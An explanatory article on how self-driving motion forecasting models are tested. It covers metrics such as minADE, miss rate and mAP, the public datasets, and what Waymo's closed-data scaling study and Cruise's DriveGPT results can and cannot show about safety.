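# Testing self-driving prediction models on closed fleet data: what the results can and cannot show about safety

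## How prediction models work and how they are tested

A self-driving car has to forecast how the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it will move over the next few seconds. The software that does this is called a prediction model, or motion forecasting model. The leading ones are neural networks that learn from recordings of real traffic. The companies that run self-driving fleets, called operators, have the largest collections. An operator can test a new model on closed data, meaning driving logs that nobody else can inspect or run a model on. Researchers elsewhere mostly rely on public benchmarks, which are released datasets with fixed tasks and scoring rules.

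A good score on either sort of data reflects how well the prediction software performs. Drawing a conclusion about safety takes several more steps, because the software is one part of the car and the recordings cover only some roads.

### Between perception and planning

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception software turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. The prediction model uses that list to forecast where each object will go. Planning software then picks a path for the car, and a control stage turns the path into steering and braking. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the forecasts as constraints on the planner. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad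 and colleagues, 2025), the planner uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could lead to a collision.

For example, a car may be waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the model forecasts that an approaching van will turn off before the junction, the planner can start the turn. If the van comes straight on instead, the car needs a corrected forecast early enough to brake.

Abdel Madjid and colleagues write that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keeps separate stages so that engineers can test each one alone, while Tesla trains a single network end to end on video. They add that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms a company runs on the road. Yao notes that competitive end-to-end systems usually still include motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

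The one-way chain from prediction to planning is a simplification, because other drivers may react to what the self-driving car does. When it edges forward, for example, an oncoming driver may slow down. Yao reports that driving becomes overly cautious when the forecasts ignore the car's own plan. The main public benchmarks still leave that plan out of the prediction task.

### What goes in and what comes out

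The model receives a track for every nearby object, which gives the object's type and recent positions, usually with its heading and speed. Most large datasets sample these tracks ten times a second. The model also receives a detailed map with lane centres, lane boundaries and crosswalks. Some datasets add the state of the traffic lights. One is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), Waymo's public set of short traffic recordings.

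*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced WOMD, reports how much each input helped a simple neural network predict the movement of vehicles. It gives the average error over eight seconds, counting only the best of six forecasts. The error was 2.63 m when the network had only the vehicle's own past track, 1.36 m when it also had the map and the interactions between road users, and 1.34 m when traffic lights were added. A single forecast that each vehicle would keep its current speed and direction was off by 11 m.

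The model outputs several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. A single path would not be enough because, for example, a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and a path between the two would run where no car drives. In the WOMD task, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, the model gets one second of history and must return six paths covering the next eight seconds, with a likelihood for each.

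Most models forecast each road user separately. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes such a marginal forecast for n road users as a product of separate distributions, p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ), and a joint forecast as one distribution over all of them, p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). At a merge, two marginal forecasts can each be plausible, with each car going first, but together amount to a crash. Yao finds that the marginal task is still more popular, since it takes less computation and is easier to score.

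Nobody has to label the correct answers by hand, because the recording shows what happened next. But it shows only one of the things that could have happened. If a lane allows cars to turn left or go straight, a forecast that a car would turn left may have been sensible even if the car went straight. Most standard metrics therefore judge a model on whichever of its several forecasts came closest to what happened.

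### How the scores work

A model makes K forecasts for one road user. The distance in metres between forecast k and the true position at time step t is d(k, t), and T is the last time step.

- minADE, the minimum average displacement error, is the smallest value among the K forecasts of [d(k, 1) + d(k, 2) + … + d(k, T)] / T.
- minFDE, the minimum final displacement error, is the smallest of d(1, T), d(2, T), …, d(K, T).
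- Miss rate = (road users for whom all K forecasts end too far from the truth) / (all road users in the test).
- brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to the closest forecast.
- Mean average precision, or mAP, = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP₈) / 8, with one average precision (AP) for each of eight shapes of path.

Testers then average minADE, minFDE and brier-minFDE over all the road users in the test set. The definitions vary slightly between sources. Shi and colleagues compute minADE on the path with the smallest final error, whereas Ettinger and colleagues use the path with the smallest average error. "Too far" also has two common meanings. The Argoverse 2 benchmark, from the former self-driving company Argo AI, uses a fixed limit of 2 m at the end of the path. WOMD has separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error, and both increase with the road user's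 speed and with how far ahead in time the prediction is.

Average precision (AP) comes from research on object detection. Precision is the share of forecasts above a probability threshold that match what actually happened, and recall is the share of road users for whom one of those forecasts matches. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it. WOMD allows one match per road user, so near-copies of a good forecast don't raise a model's score. Averaging AP over eight trajectory shapes (among them straight, left, right, U-turns and stationary) keeps the many cars that drive straight from outweighing the few that make U-turns.

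A model might make three forecasts for a car, ending 0.8, 3.0 and 6.0 m from the car's actual final position, and give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The minFDE is 0.8 m, an excellent score, and the case counts as a hit under the 2 m rule. But the forecast the model rated most likely was 3 m off, about the width of a traffic lane. Weighting each error by its probability gives an average of 0.08 + 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.38 m.

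The brier-minFDE is 0.8 + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.61. The penalty only partly reflects the problem, because it can never exceed 1 however misleading the probabilities are, but it can change a ranking. A second model whose closest path ended 1.5 m from the truth, with a probability of 0.9, would score worse on minFDE (1.5 against 0.8) but better on brier-minFDE (1.51 against 1.61). Average precision (AP) penalizes the first model more heavily. With a 2 m limit and this car as the whole test set, the two most likely forecasts are both wrong and the third is the match, so AP is one third. If the model had given its best forecast the highest probability, AP would have been 1.

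Rankings on real leaderboards also depend on the metric. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of its benchmark's ranking from December 2022. The winning model, BANet, had the best brier-minFDE (1.92, against 1.96 for a version of GANet), but GANet was ahead on minFDE (1.34 m against 1.36 m) and miss rate (0.17 against 0.19). The gap between the best of six forecasts and the likeliest one was much larger than any gap between the two models. BANet's likeliest forecast ended 4.61 m from the truth on average, compared with 1.36 m for its best of six, and missed in 60% of cases.

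Distance scores also improve when a model makes more guesses. Ettinger and colleagues found that one model's minADE kept falling as it produced more forecasts, while its mAP peaked at three forecasts for the shorter horizons and at six for eight seconds. They proposed mAP partly for that reason. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) finds no consensus on metrics. WOMD uses mAP and Argoverse 2 uses brier-minFDE, so figures from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

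All five metrics also ignore the direction of an error. A forecast that puts a cyclist 1.5 m too far from the car's path scores the same as one that puts the cyclist 1.5 m too close, though the planner may brake for only one of them. Shi and colleagues describe versions of the distance metrics that weight each road user's error by its effect on the planner's costs, but the two benchmarks do not use these versions to rank models.

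### Kinds of test

Developers divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set, and the developers use the validation set to compare versions and adjust settings, and the test set for the final score. WOMD uses 70% of its scenes for training and 15% for each of the other parts, while Argoverse 2 uses 80% and 10%. On public benchmarks, the organisers publish only the first seconds of each test scene and keep the rest on a server, which scores the forecasts that teams upload.

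Hiding the answers makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but it does not make the test scenes different from the training scenes. Argoverse 2 assigns its scenes to the three parts at random, so a test scene may come from the same city and season as thousands of training scenes, recorded by the same fleet and selected by the same rules. This is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data, for example in city, sensors or type of situation.

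Such differences can be large even within one fleet. Wilson and colleagues found 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds in their Miami data as in their Detroit data. All of Argoverse 2 comes from one country. *CAMNet* (2025) points out this limit and describes a second dataset, which its researchers gathered from roadside units in Modena, Italy. Different datasets can also cover the same roads. Because nuScenes and nuPlan both cover Boston and Singapore and share city maps, *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained its model on only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan, to avoid testing it on streets from the training data. Datasets differ in format too, which complicates comparisons between them.

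Tests also differ in whether the model's forecasts affect what happens next. An open-loop test compares the forecasts with a recording, which stays the same whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the forecasts influence how the car drives, either in a simulator or on a road. Suppose a model wrongly forecasts that a cyclist will give way. An open-loop test records an error of a few metres. In a closed-loop test, the planner may make the car pull out, so that the cyclist has to brake or swerve. The car may also stop in time, in which case the error does no harm.

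Nearly all benchmark results for prediction models are open-loop. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual benchmarks for this, and for testing prediction in isolation with much cleaner input than a car has on the road. WOMD's tracks, for example, come from labelling software that runs on powerful computers after the drive. The software works out where an object was from earlier sensor readings and also from later ones, which a car in traffic does not have. Ettinger and colleagues had a good reason to use such tracks, since they wanted to measure how well models handle behaviour without interference from sensor noise, and their software was nearly as accurate as human labellers. However, a WOMD score leaves out the errors that reach a prediction model from the perception stage.

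### The main public datasets

The table's figures for WOMD come from Ettinger and colleagues, those for Argoverse 2 and nuScenes from Wilson and colleagues, and those for nuPlan and NVIDIA's dataset from *ReDrive* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving.

| Dataset | Company | Where | How much | Choice of scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WOMD | Waymo | Six US cities | 574 hours in 20-second segments | Database search for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns |
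| Argoverse 2 (motion forecasting) | Argo AI | Six US cities | 763 hours in 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds | Software score for crowded, unusual or complex scenes |
| nuScenes | nuTonomy, later Motional | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 hours in 1,000 scenes | No mining for interesting scenes, according to Wilson and colleagues |
| nuPlan | Motional | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | About 1,200 hours, 120 of them with sensor data | More than 30 types of situation, meant for testing planners |
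| PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles | NVIDIA | 25 countries, more than 2,500 cities | About 1,700 hours in 306,152 clips | Broad spread of places, weather and traffic |

Each of these datasets comes from one company, and most come from that company's own self-driving fleet. The public benchmarks are therefore not fully independent of closed data. Ettinger and colleagues selected WOMD from a collection of recordings "orders of magnitude larger", which Waymo did not release. People outside Waymo can check a model's score on the published part, but they can't check how that part compares with the rest.

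The selection rules are public, at least in outline. For WOMD, engineers wrote small logical statements, such as one car changing lanes or two road users crossing paths within a given time, and combined them into database queries. They also favoured test objects that did not move in a straight line at constant speed. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues write that "much of driving is boring", and they wanted researchers to work on the rest. They started from fleet logs already tagged for interesting or difficult events. Software then scored each track on five counts: the type of object, its motion, the complexity of the map, the other road users nearby and its relation to the self-driving car. The track with the highest score became the one to predict. When the team ran an existing model on the result, it missed more often on tracks with higher scores, as they had intended.

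That makes for a better research tool but a worse estimate of everyday performance. BANet's miss rate of 0.19 on Argoverse 2 does not mean that one forecast in five would fail on an ordinary drive, and no published weighting converts the benchmark figure into a rate for ordinary driving. Hours of driving are also a poor guide. An older dataset, Lyft Level 5, has more than 1,000 hours of driving by 20 vehicles, as *UniPlanner* (2025) reports, but the cars drove along the same 10 km of road.

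Recent releases cover rarer events and more places. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) has only about 12 hours of driving, in 4,021 segments that the company picked for situations with a frequency below 0.03%. It is meant for systems that drive directly from camera images, so it adds little to the testing of separate prediction models. NVIDIA's dataset has by far the widest geographic coverage, but its terms are restrictive. The licence on a subset of about 1,100 clips, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, permits use only for internal development with NVIDIA technology, expires after twelve months and treats benchmarking results as confidential information. Data on those terms can help to train a model but are a weak basis for outside review, which depends on publishing results.

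Most exceptions to the single-company pattern are small or narrow. *PAVE* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), offers more than 100 hours of data from several production vehicle models driving in autonomous mode. *COTTA* (2026) uses a South Korean dataset of 20,739 scenes from two vehicles on fixed routes in two cities. KITScenes, the subject of *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), had German and European public funding, and its detailed maps alone took more than 10,000 hours of annotation and checking. Few university groups can fund such work at the scale of a fleet.

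### Four claims of rising strength

People draw different conclusions from a good forecasting result. The four claims below are ordered from most modest to most ambitious, and testing one does not provide all the evidence needed for the next.

1. *This model beats that one on these logs.* An open-loop, in-distribution test is enough, provided that both models face the same unseen scenes and the same metric. On a public benchmark anyone can repeat the comparison. On closed data only the operator can.

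2. *It will do so on other roads.* This takes an out-of-distribution test. Both models may well get worse on unfamiliar roads, and the claim survives that as long as their order stays the same. Wang and colleagues regard every dataset, however large, as a "narrow snapshot" of real behaviour, so one new city is better evidence than none and still leaves most roads untested.

3. *Better forecasts make the car drive better.* Here the forecasts have to pass through a planner, in a closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues warn that an improvement in prediction alone need not improve the whole system, and forecast scores and driving quality can in fact diverge. A planner may gain nothing from an extra half metre of accuracy on a parked van, and a great deal from a slightly better probability that a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

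4. *The car crashes less than human drivers.* This is a claim about the whole vehicle, with its sensors, planner and brakes, on the roads where the operator chooses to run it. The evidence for it is a count of crashes over a known distance, set against the human rate in comparable conditions. None of the forecasting metrics enters into it. A low crash rate does not show that the prediction model is good, either, since a cautious planner that keeps wide margins can make up for mediocre forecasts.

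## Waymo's 2025 scaling study: a result that rests on closed data alone

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested how much prediction models improve when trained with more computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), they found that forecasts kept improving over the whole range they tried, and that cars steered by the larger models did better in simulation. All of the evidence comes from Waymo's own logs, and the team reports no score on a public dataset, so nobody outside the company can repeat the result.

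### The data and the models

The logs come from cars that safety drivers drove by hand. The researchers excluded every mile that a car had driven even partly by itself, and they describe this as a quality measure. They took 59.8 million 30-second segments, covering 5.6 million miles, from nearly 6 million separate runs. The total is given as 447,000 hours in their table and about 500,000 in their abstract. At a full 30 seconds each, the segments would add up to about 498,000 hours. Some may be shorter, but the paper does not explain the difference.

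Each of the 541 million training examples has five seconds of history and eleven seconds of future. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds within a segment, so neighbouring examples share most of their content.

The models follow the design of *MotionLM*. One part of the network processes the map, the traffic lights and the recent tracks. A second part jointly forecasts the movements of eight road users, which can include the self-driving car. It forecasts one short movement at a time, much as a language model writes one word after another. At each step it picks every road user's next movement from a fixed list, based on the earlier movements of all eight.

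Training lowers the model's cross-entropy loss. For a single movement, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the movement that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Unlike minADE, this loss is high when the model makes a correct guess but gives it a low probability.

The team trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They set seven computing budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and trained models of several sizes on each. A larger model needs more computation per example, so it trains on fewer examples within the same budget. The best size lies in between, because a very small model can't capture complicated traffic however long it trains, and a very large one has to stop training too early. The researchers found the best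 size for each budget by fitting a parabola to the models' final losses and taking its lowest point.

### What the power laws mean

The best sizes grew with the budget in a regular way. If C is the amount of computation, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training examples, then

- N grows in proportion to C^0.63, with an error of ±0.08 on the exponent
- D grows in proportion to C^0.44, with an error of ±0.06.

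With ten times the computation, a developer should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data, which is roughly the ratio of the exponents for model size and data. If both exponents are at the extremes of their error ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 1.9.

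These exponents help divide up a compute budget, but they don't measure how much the forecasts improve. To measure that, the team plotted the lowest loss reached at each budget. Under a pure power law, L = aC^b with a negative b, every tenfold increase in computation (C) reduces the loss (L) by the same factor. The measured losses departed from this pattern, flattening at the larger budgets. A power law with an added constant, L = aC^b + L∞, fitted them significantly better.

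The constant limits how far further training can reduce the loss. Suppose that L = C^−0.3 + 2, where L is the loss and C is the computation in units of the smallest budget (these numbers are invented). The loss starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.5 with ten times the computation, 2.25 with a hundred times and 2.13 with a thousand times. Without the constant, it would halve at each step and approach zero.

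It is unclear what sets the constant in Waymo's case. Part of it may come from traffic itself, since no model can reliably predict which way an undecided driver will turn. The researchers mainly suspect other causes: a dataset still too small for the largest compute budgets, overlap between examples, and the basic description of each scene given to the models. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits the same form of curve to models that generate driving video.

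Both measures of error in metres also fell with more computation. The team drew 64 forecasts from each model, condensed them into 12, and computed minADE and an average error weighted by probability. But the researchers caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for these metrics, and a parabola fitted the points better. The work on language models that made such laws well known covered seven orders of magnitude, while this study covered a little over two.

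The most useful finding for a car maker may be that, with the same amount of training compute, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Small models run quickly, so the computer in the car could run a model improved by longer training.

### The driving test

To test driving, the researchers turned each forecasting model into a planner. They trained it a little further to produce a path for the self-driving car alone and to follow a rough route. Even for the smallest model, this took only about a thousandth of the computation used in the original training.

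Each planner then drove through 30-second scenes in a simulator. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, and software trained to imitate real road users controlled the rest. Every tenth of a second, the planner proposed 128 new paths, and the car followed the one selected by a formula.

The formula gives a path a higher score if it lies close to the other 127, and adds a bonus for progress along the route. The size of that bonus, α, controls how assertively the car drives. Without tuning, one model might creep into junctions while another pushed ahead, and the comparison would partly reflect driving style. So the team tuned α for each model until all of them had a similar ratio of runs in which the car got much further than the human driver had to runs in which it fell well behind.

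A run counts as a failure if the car

- makes significantly more progress than the human driver did in the same scene,
- makes significantly less progress, or
- causes a collision.

The number of failures fell as the training budget rose, again following a power law with a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Several earlier studies contradict this, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, while theirs changed only the scale.

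The failure count mostly measures how closely the car imitates a human driver, which is only loosely related to safety. A car may fail for waiting for a pedestrian because the human driver went first, yet pass after entering a tight gap as the human driver did, provided it causes no collision. Hard braking and near misses do not count as failures by themselves.

The paper also counts all failures equally and reports only their total. Suppose a small model fails in 130 of 1,000 scenes. It is too far ahead in 60, too far behind in 60, and causes a collision in 10. A larger model fails in 94 scenes and is too far ahead in 40, too far behind in 40, and causes a collision in 14. Total failures have fallen by 28% while collisions have risen by 40%, and the two cars are equally assertive by the team's measure. Nothing suggests that this happened at Waymo, but the published curve cannot rule it out.

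The team selected the scenes for "interestingness and diversity", so the count, like a score on WOMD or Argoverse 2, does not estimate everyday performance. They also tuned α on the scenes they used for the final score. This probably improved the score only slightly, because each model had a single adjustable number, but tuning and scoring on separate scenes would have removed the doubt.

In its public post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, Waymo goes further than the paper, saying the closed-loop result suggests that more data and computation can improve "real-world AV performance". The study included no road tests. Its closed-loop curve also plots results against computation, with model size and data growing together, so it does not isolate the effect of more data.

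The planners in the scaling study are not the models Waymo uses to carry passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system that, unlike those planners, learns partly by trial and error in simulation and has a separate layer of software to check the paths that the learned model proposes.

### The case for closed data

Waymo had an obvious reason not to use its public dataset, WOMD. The closed collection is nearly 800 times as large, and a scaling study needs the extra data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) tried a smaller version of such a study on WOMD and found that larger models brought significant gains when there was enough training data, but getting enough required enlarging the dataset artificially.

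Scale is a stronger argument for training on closed data than for testing on it, because testing needs far fewer scenes if they are well chosen. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the returns on training data shrink as more is added. They used up to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's closed data and estimated that cutting their model's final error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% about 273,000 more. Their model forecast only the car's own path, from a single camera. A version with a larger image network needed about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's results with 8,192, so how much data is enough depends heavily on the model.

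Rare events are a better argument for closed data than hours of driving, because a large fleet encounters situations that a small dataset may not contain at all. Waymo makes this argument most forcefully about its autonomous driving, which had passed 100 million miles by December 2025, and writes that there is "simply no substitute" for it. The scaling study used none of those miles, so its case for closed data rests on 5.6 million miles of manual driving, which Waymo itself considers less informative.

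A targeted collection can also be very useful. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked with about 30,000 hours of driving at the Chinese car maker Li Auto. When they raised the number of examples of one difficult situation from 4,972 to 21,836 and kept the total training data constant, the average error in that situation fell by a third. An operator could publish a few thousand such scenes without releasing its whole archive, and Waymo has done something similar with WOD-E2E.

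Waymo (2026) describes another option, a simulation model that can send the car down a different route through a recorded scene, or change the road layout and the behaviour of other road users. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company uses the model to train on unusual situations. Outside testers could in principle use such artificial scenes too, although Waymo maintains that simulation cannot replace autonomous driving on real roads.

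Operators can also argue that only their own logs match the sensors on the deployed car. This match matters a great deal for a model that works from camera images. It matters less for the models in the scaling study, which used tracks, a map and traffic lights in much the same limited format as WOMD. It still has some value, because the tracks contain the errors of Waymo's perception software. But fleets change their hardware. Waymo's newer Ojai, a car built by Zeekr, carries the sixth generation of the company's driving technology (photograph in Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Baniodeh and colleagues do not state which generations recorded their logs.

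One of their side experiments weakens the sensor argument a little further. The researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out the self-driving car's own path, then tested them on predicting that path. The models did reasonably well. Ten miles of observed traffic were about as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. Models might therefore be able to learn from recordings that other people make, for instance from the roadside. However, the researchers note that Waymo's own vehicle platform recorded all the data, so the experiment did not include any independent recordings.

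Keeping test scenes closed prevents rivals from training on them, but Waymo was testing its own models and holds both the training and test scenes. The greater risk is that the two sets are too alike. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found this problem in NAVSIM, a public benchmark for end-to-end driving that draws on nuPlan. They found that 89.6% of test scenes lay within 4 m of a training scene.

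The researchers retrained several models on a new split of the data, in which the training and test scenes came from different places. They then compared the old and new versions on scenes that neither had trained on. On a 100-point scale, the three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after retraining, while a simple model without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For the model with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points at places where one of the original training drives had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere, which means the original models had partly learned the places.

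The figures may not apply to Waymo's models, which receive a map and so gain less from memorizing road layouts. They could still learn that most drivers turn left at a particular junction. Poh and colleagues could find and measure the overlap because the benchmark's data are open. An operator with closed data can still address the overlap. Naumann and colleagues split NVIDIA's logs into separate geographical regions for training and testing, and described how they did it.

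Privacy is a weaker argument here. Street recordings show faces and number plates, but Waymo blurs both in the images it releases, and the models in the scaling study used no images. Tracks can also be sensitive if they show a car leaving the same house every morning. That is a reason to be careful about releasing 447,000 hours of them, but not to withhold average scores by city.

The commercial argument for keeping the logs closed is stronger. Logs are expensive to collect, and competitors could train on them. In the Superior Court of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2022), a judge ruled provisionally for Waymo when it sought to keep parts of its permit application from a member of the public, and thought the company very likely to win on trade secrets. But the dispute was not about driving logs, and nobody had filed an argument on the other side. Even if the logs are trade secrets, an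 outside auditor could still run agreed tests under a confidentiality agreement.

In the terms for its open dataset, Waymo tells users not to judge any vehicle's real-life performance with the data. Anyone who wants to assess the deployed system therefore needs data that only Waymo can provide, which adds to the case for closed testing.

### What an outsider cannot check

The paper describes the models and training in detail, but much less is public about the data. Several gaps affect how far a reader can rely on the result.

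- *How Waymo selected the scenes.* The researchers mention "simple filtering and deduplication" to keep the data valid, interesting and diverse. They give neither the rules nor the share of scenes that they discarded. For the driving test they do not give the number of scenes or define "significantly" more or less progress.
- *How close the test scenes are to the training scenes.* The team used separate validation data, but does not report whether they come from the same streets, or from other segments of the same trips.
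- *Results by city.* The paper names San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles as examples. It has separate loss curves for the self-driving car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and none for separate places. A gain in one city could hide a standstill in another.
- *Results by situation.* The data include freeways and construction zones, in unknown amounts. Their presence does not show that a model handles them well. In November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports, though nothing connects those incidents to the models in the study.
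- *Performance on another fleet's data.* Every recording comes from one vehicle platform. Other cars have different sensors and perception software, and their tracks contain different errors.
- *The simulator.* The simulated road users decide whether a risky move ends in a collision. If they give way more readily than real drivers do, the failure count will be too low.

Waymo could fill most of these gaps without releasing any logs by publishing its selection rules, the distances between training and test scenes, and a breakdown of the failures. Readers would still have to trust the company's figures unless outsiders could access the data or test the models.

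The researchers acknowledge three limits: the single platform, the narrow range of budgets and the basic input features. They also list the geographical mix of the data as a subject for further study. They do not discuss the overlap between training and test locations.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Nobody outside Waymo has the logs to replicate the study. The nearest follow-up uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models to imitate the recorded cars, using more and more scenes, and tested them in a simulator. Performance improved along a curve similar to the one in Waymo's study, then levelled off at around 20,000 nine-second scenes, which is only about 50 hours of driving.

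This supports the general shape of Waymo's curves but not their exponents. The outside team varied the number of scenes instead of the computing budget, and had to drop scenes with traffic lights and overpasses because of its simulator. The early plateau also seems to come from the team's simple model, since Waymo's models kept improving with far more data. WOMD is also a Waymo dataset, so the result provides little evidence about other fleets.

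Jeon and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to extract, from the models' internal signals, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more training data, the models got better at ignoring distant traffic. In near-collisions, however, they detected the critical vehicle too late, despite good overall scores in the simulator. Waymo's failure count could hide the same weakness, because it counts a near miss as a success if the car's progress matches the human driver's.

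### Which claims the study supports

The study gives good evidence for the first of the four claims, that one model performs better than another on these logs. The researchers trained 84 models of one design, compared them under equal budgets and found a consistent trend in both loss and distance errors. Doubt remains because outsiders cannot check the figures.

The study does not test the second claim, that the advantage holds on other roads. Data from several cities make this more plausible than data from one would. But the paper reports no tests in cities missing from the training data or on another company's recordings.

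The study partly supports the third claim, that better forecasts make the car drive better. Models with more forecasting training imitated human drivers more closely when used as planners in simulation. However, the same network did both the forecasting and the planning, which differs from putting better forecasts into an existing planner. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

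The study provides no evidence for or against the fourth claim, that the car crashes less often than human drivers. None of its models drove a real car, and there is no human crash rate to compare with its simulated failures.

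## Cruise's DriveGPT: a closed dataset checked against a public one

Cruise, then the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), recalled its cars in 2023 after one wrongly predicted how a bus would move. In December 2024, some months before Waymo's scaling study, Cruise researchers released *DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024). They had trained forecasting models on up to 120 million examples of human driving from Cruise's closed logs. Unlike Waymo's team, they also reported scores on a public benchmark, WOMD.

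On Cruise's own data, extra training examples cut the average error by half and one measure of collisions by four fifths. On WOMD, pretraining on the same closed data reduced the average error by less than 1%. This small gain does not refute the larger one, because the two tests differ in many ways.

### The model

DriveGPT has much the same design as *MotionLM* and Waymo's scaling models, with an encoder that processes the scene and a decoder that builds the path step by step. Waymo's models forecast eight road users jointly, while DriveGPT forecasts one.

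Each action that the decoder can pick is a correction to constant speed and direction:

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + action

If a car moved 5 m in the last step, an action of zero moves it another 5 m, and an action of −0.5 m along its path moves it 4.5 m. Cars rarely change speed or direction abruptly, so a short list of actions can cover most driving.

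The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which depends on the steps before it:

P(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s_T | s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

During training, the model receives the true positions up to each step and learns to choose the listed action closest to the driver's next movement. When predicting, it builds on its own earlier choices. The researchers sample many paths this way and condense them into six.

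The DriveGPT researchers trained models with between 1.5 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest was about three times the size of any driving model published at the time, but it did not perform best. On the full dataset, increasing model size reduced the loss only up to about 94 million parameters. The largest models overfitted, learning details of the training examples that did not help with new ones. The researchers concluded that they had too little data. Even at the three largest computing budgets, the smallest model in each comparison did best, since it could be trained on the most examples with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues, who had over four times as many examples, found that model size should grow faster than the amount of data.

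### The closed data and the validation set

Huang, Wolff and colleagues describe the data more fully in the version they published in 2025. The 120 million segments come mostly from urban streets in several cities in the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and are split evenly between day and night. Cruise chose them from millions of miles of human driving to balance locations and difficult situations, such as construction zones, double-parked vehicles and close encounters with pedestrians.

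Cruise's data covers three countries, a broader base than WOMD or Argoverse 2, which each cover six US cities. Cruise could have used this breadth for an informative test, training a model on the American and Emirati segments and evaluating it on the Japanese ones, where traffic drives on the left. Instead, the researchers measured the loss on 10 million samples "drawn from the same distribution as the training data, with no overlap".

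A test set of that size makes chance errors very small, but it still comes from the same distribution as the training data. As in Waymo's study, the training and test sets may share junctions or even drives. Without a breakdown by country, we can't tell whether the gains were similar in all three.

### The gain on Cruise's own data

For the driving scores, Huang and colleagues had the model plan the self-driving car's own path. They trained a 26-million-parameter model on datasets of different sizes and scored its six paths against what the human driver had done. The smallest dataset, with 2.2 million samples, was about the size of WOMD.

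When the training data grew from 2.2 million to 120 million samples, minADE fell from 1.000 to 0.489 and the collision rate fell from 1.000 to 0.196. These figures have no units because the researchers divided every score by that of the model trained on the least data, to highlight the relative changes.

Dividing by the first model's collision rate removes the information that matters most for safety, which is how often the paths actually run into something. If 5% of the first model's paths did, the second model's rate would be 0.98%, or about one path in a hundred. If the first model's rate were 0.05%, the second's would be 0.0098%, or about one in ten thousand. Both pairs of rates give a normalised figure of 0.196, but in the first case the planner would still receive a dangerous path every few seconds.

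Normalised figures also don't show how many events a result is based on. A fall from 51 collisions to 10 gives 0.196, and so does a fall from 51,000 to 10,000. Chance matters a good deal with ten events, since a process that produces ten on average will often produce six or fourteen, but it would hardly matter with 10,000.

The collision score is the share of planned paths that overlap with stationary road users, such as parked cars. Leaving out moving road users makes some sense in an open-loop test, because a recorded car cannot brake or swerve when the planned path departs from what the human driver did. But a planner needs forecasts mainly for road users that move, and under this score a path that cuts across an oncoming van does not count as a collision.

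The validation loss hardly changed between 26 million and 163 million parameters, but the driving scores kept improving up to 94 million, and the collision score improved again at 163 million. If Cruise had chosen its model by the loss alone, it might have picked a smaller one whose plans led to more collisions.

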